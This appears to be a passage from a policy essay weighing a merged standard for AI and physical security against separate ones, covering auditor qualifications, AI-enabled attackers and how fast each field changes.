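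The best reply to the objection about duties is that a merged standard can assign them by role, as the AI Controls Matrix does for five kinds of company. A law could still make only the developer's part compulsory. This largely answers the objection, but it leaves a practical difficulty with auditors. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) reproduces a rule that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit team must collectively know every control in Annex A of that standard. Under the same rule, a team auditing the retailer against a merged standard would need to understand shielded racks and the vetting of custodians, so the committee would have to divide the auditors' qualifications by role too.

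Separation also makes sense because the attackers differ, though perhaps by less than they used to. OpenAI expects many models from other developers to reach similar hacking abilities soon, and warns that AI-enabled attackers will be faster and better coordinated than human ones. A fraudster might then attack the retailer with skill that only states used to have. This weakens the case for separate software defences much more than the case for separate rules on buildings, hardware and staff, because a fraudster with a capable agent is still unlikely to bribe an engineer or tamper with a shipment of chips.

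The difference in pace is harder to deal with in a merged standard. New ways of hiding instructions in an email can appear within weeks, while a shielded data centre takes years to build. The committee could keep the merged standard general and put the details of new attacks in separate guidance, for which ISO allows quicker formats. That would probably work, but it would partly split the two subjects into separate documents again.
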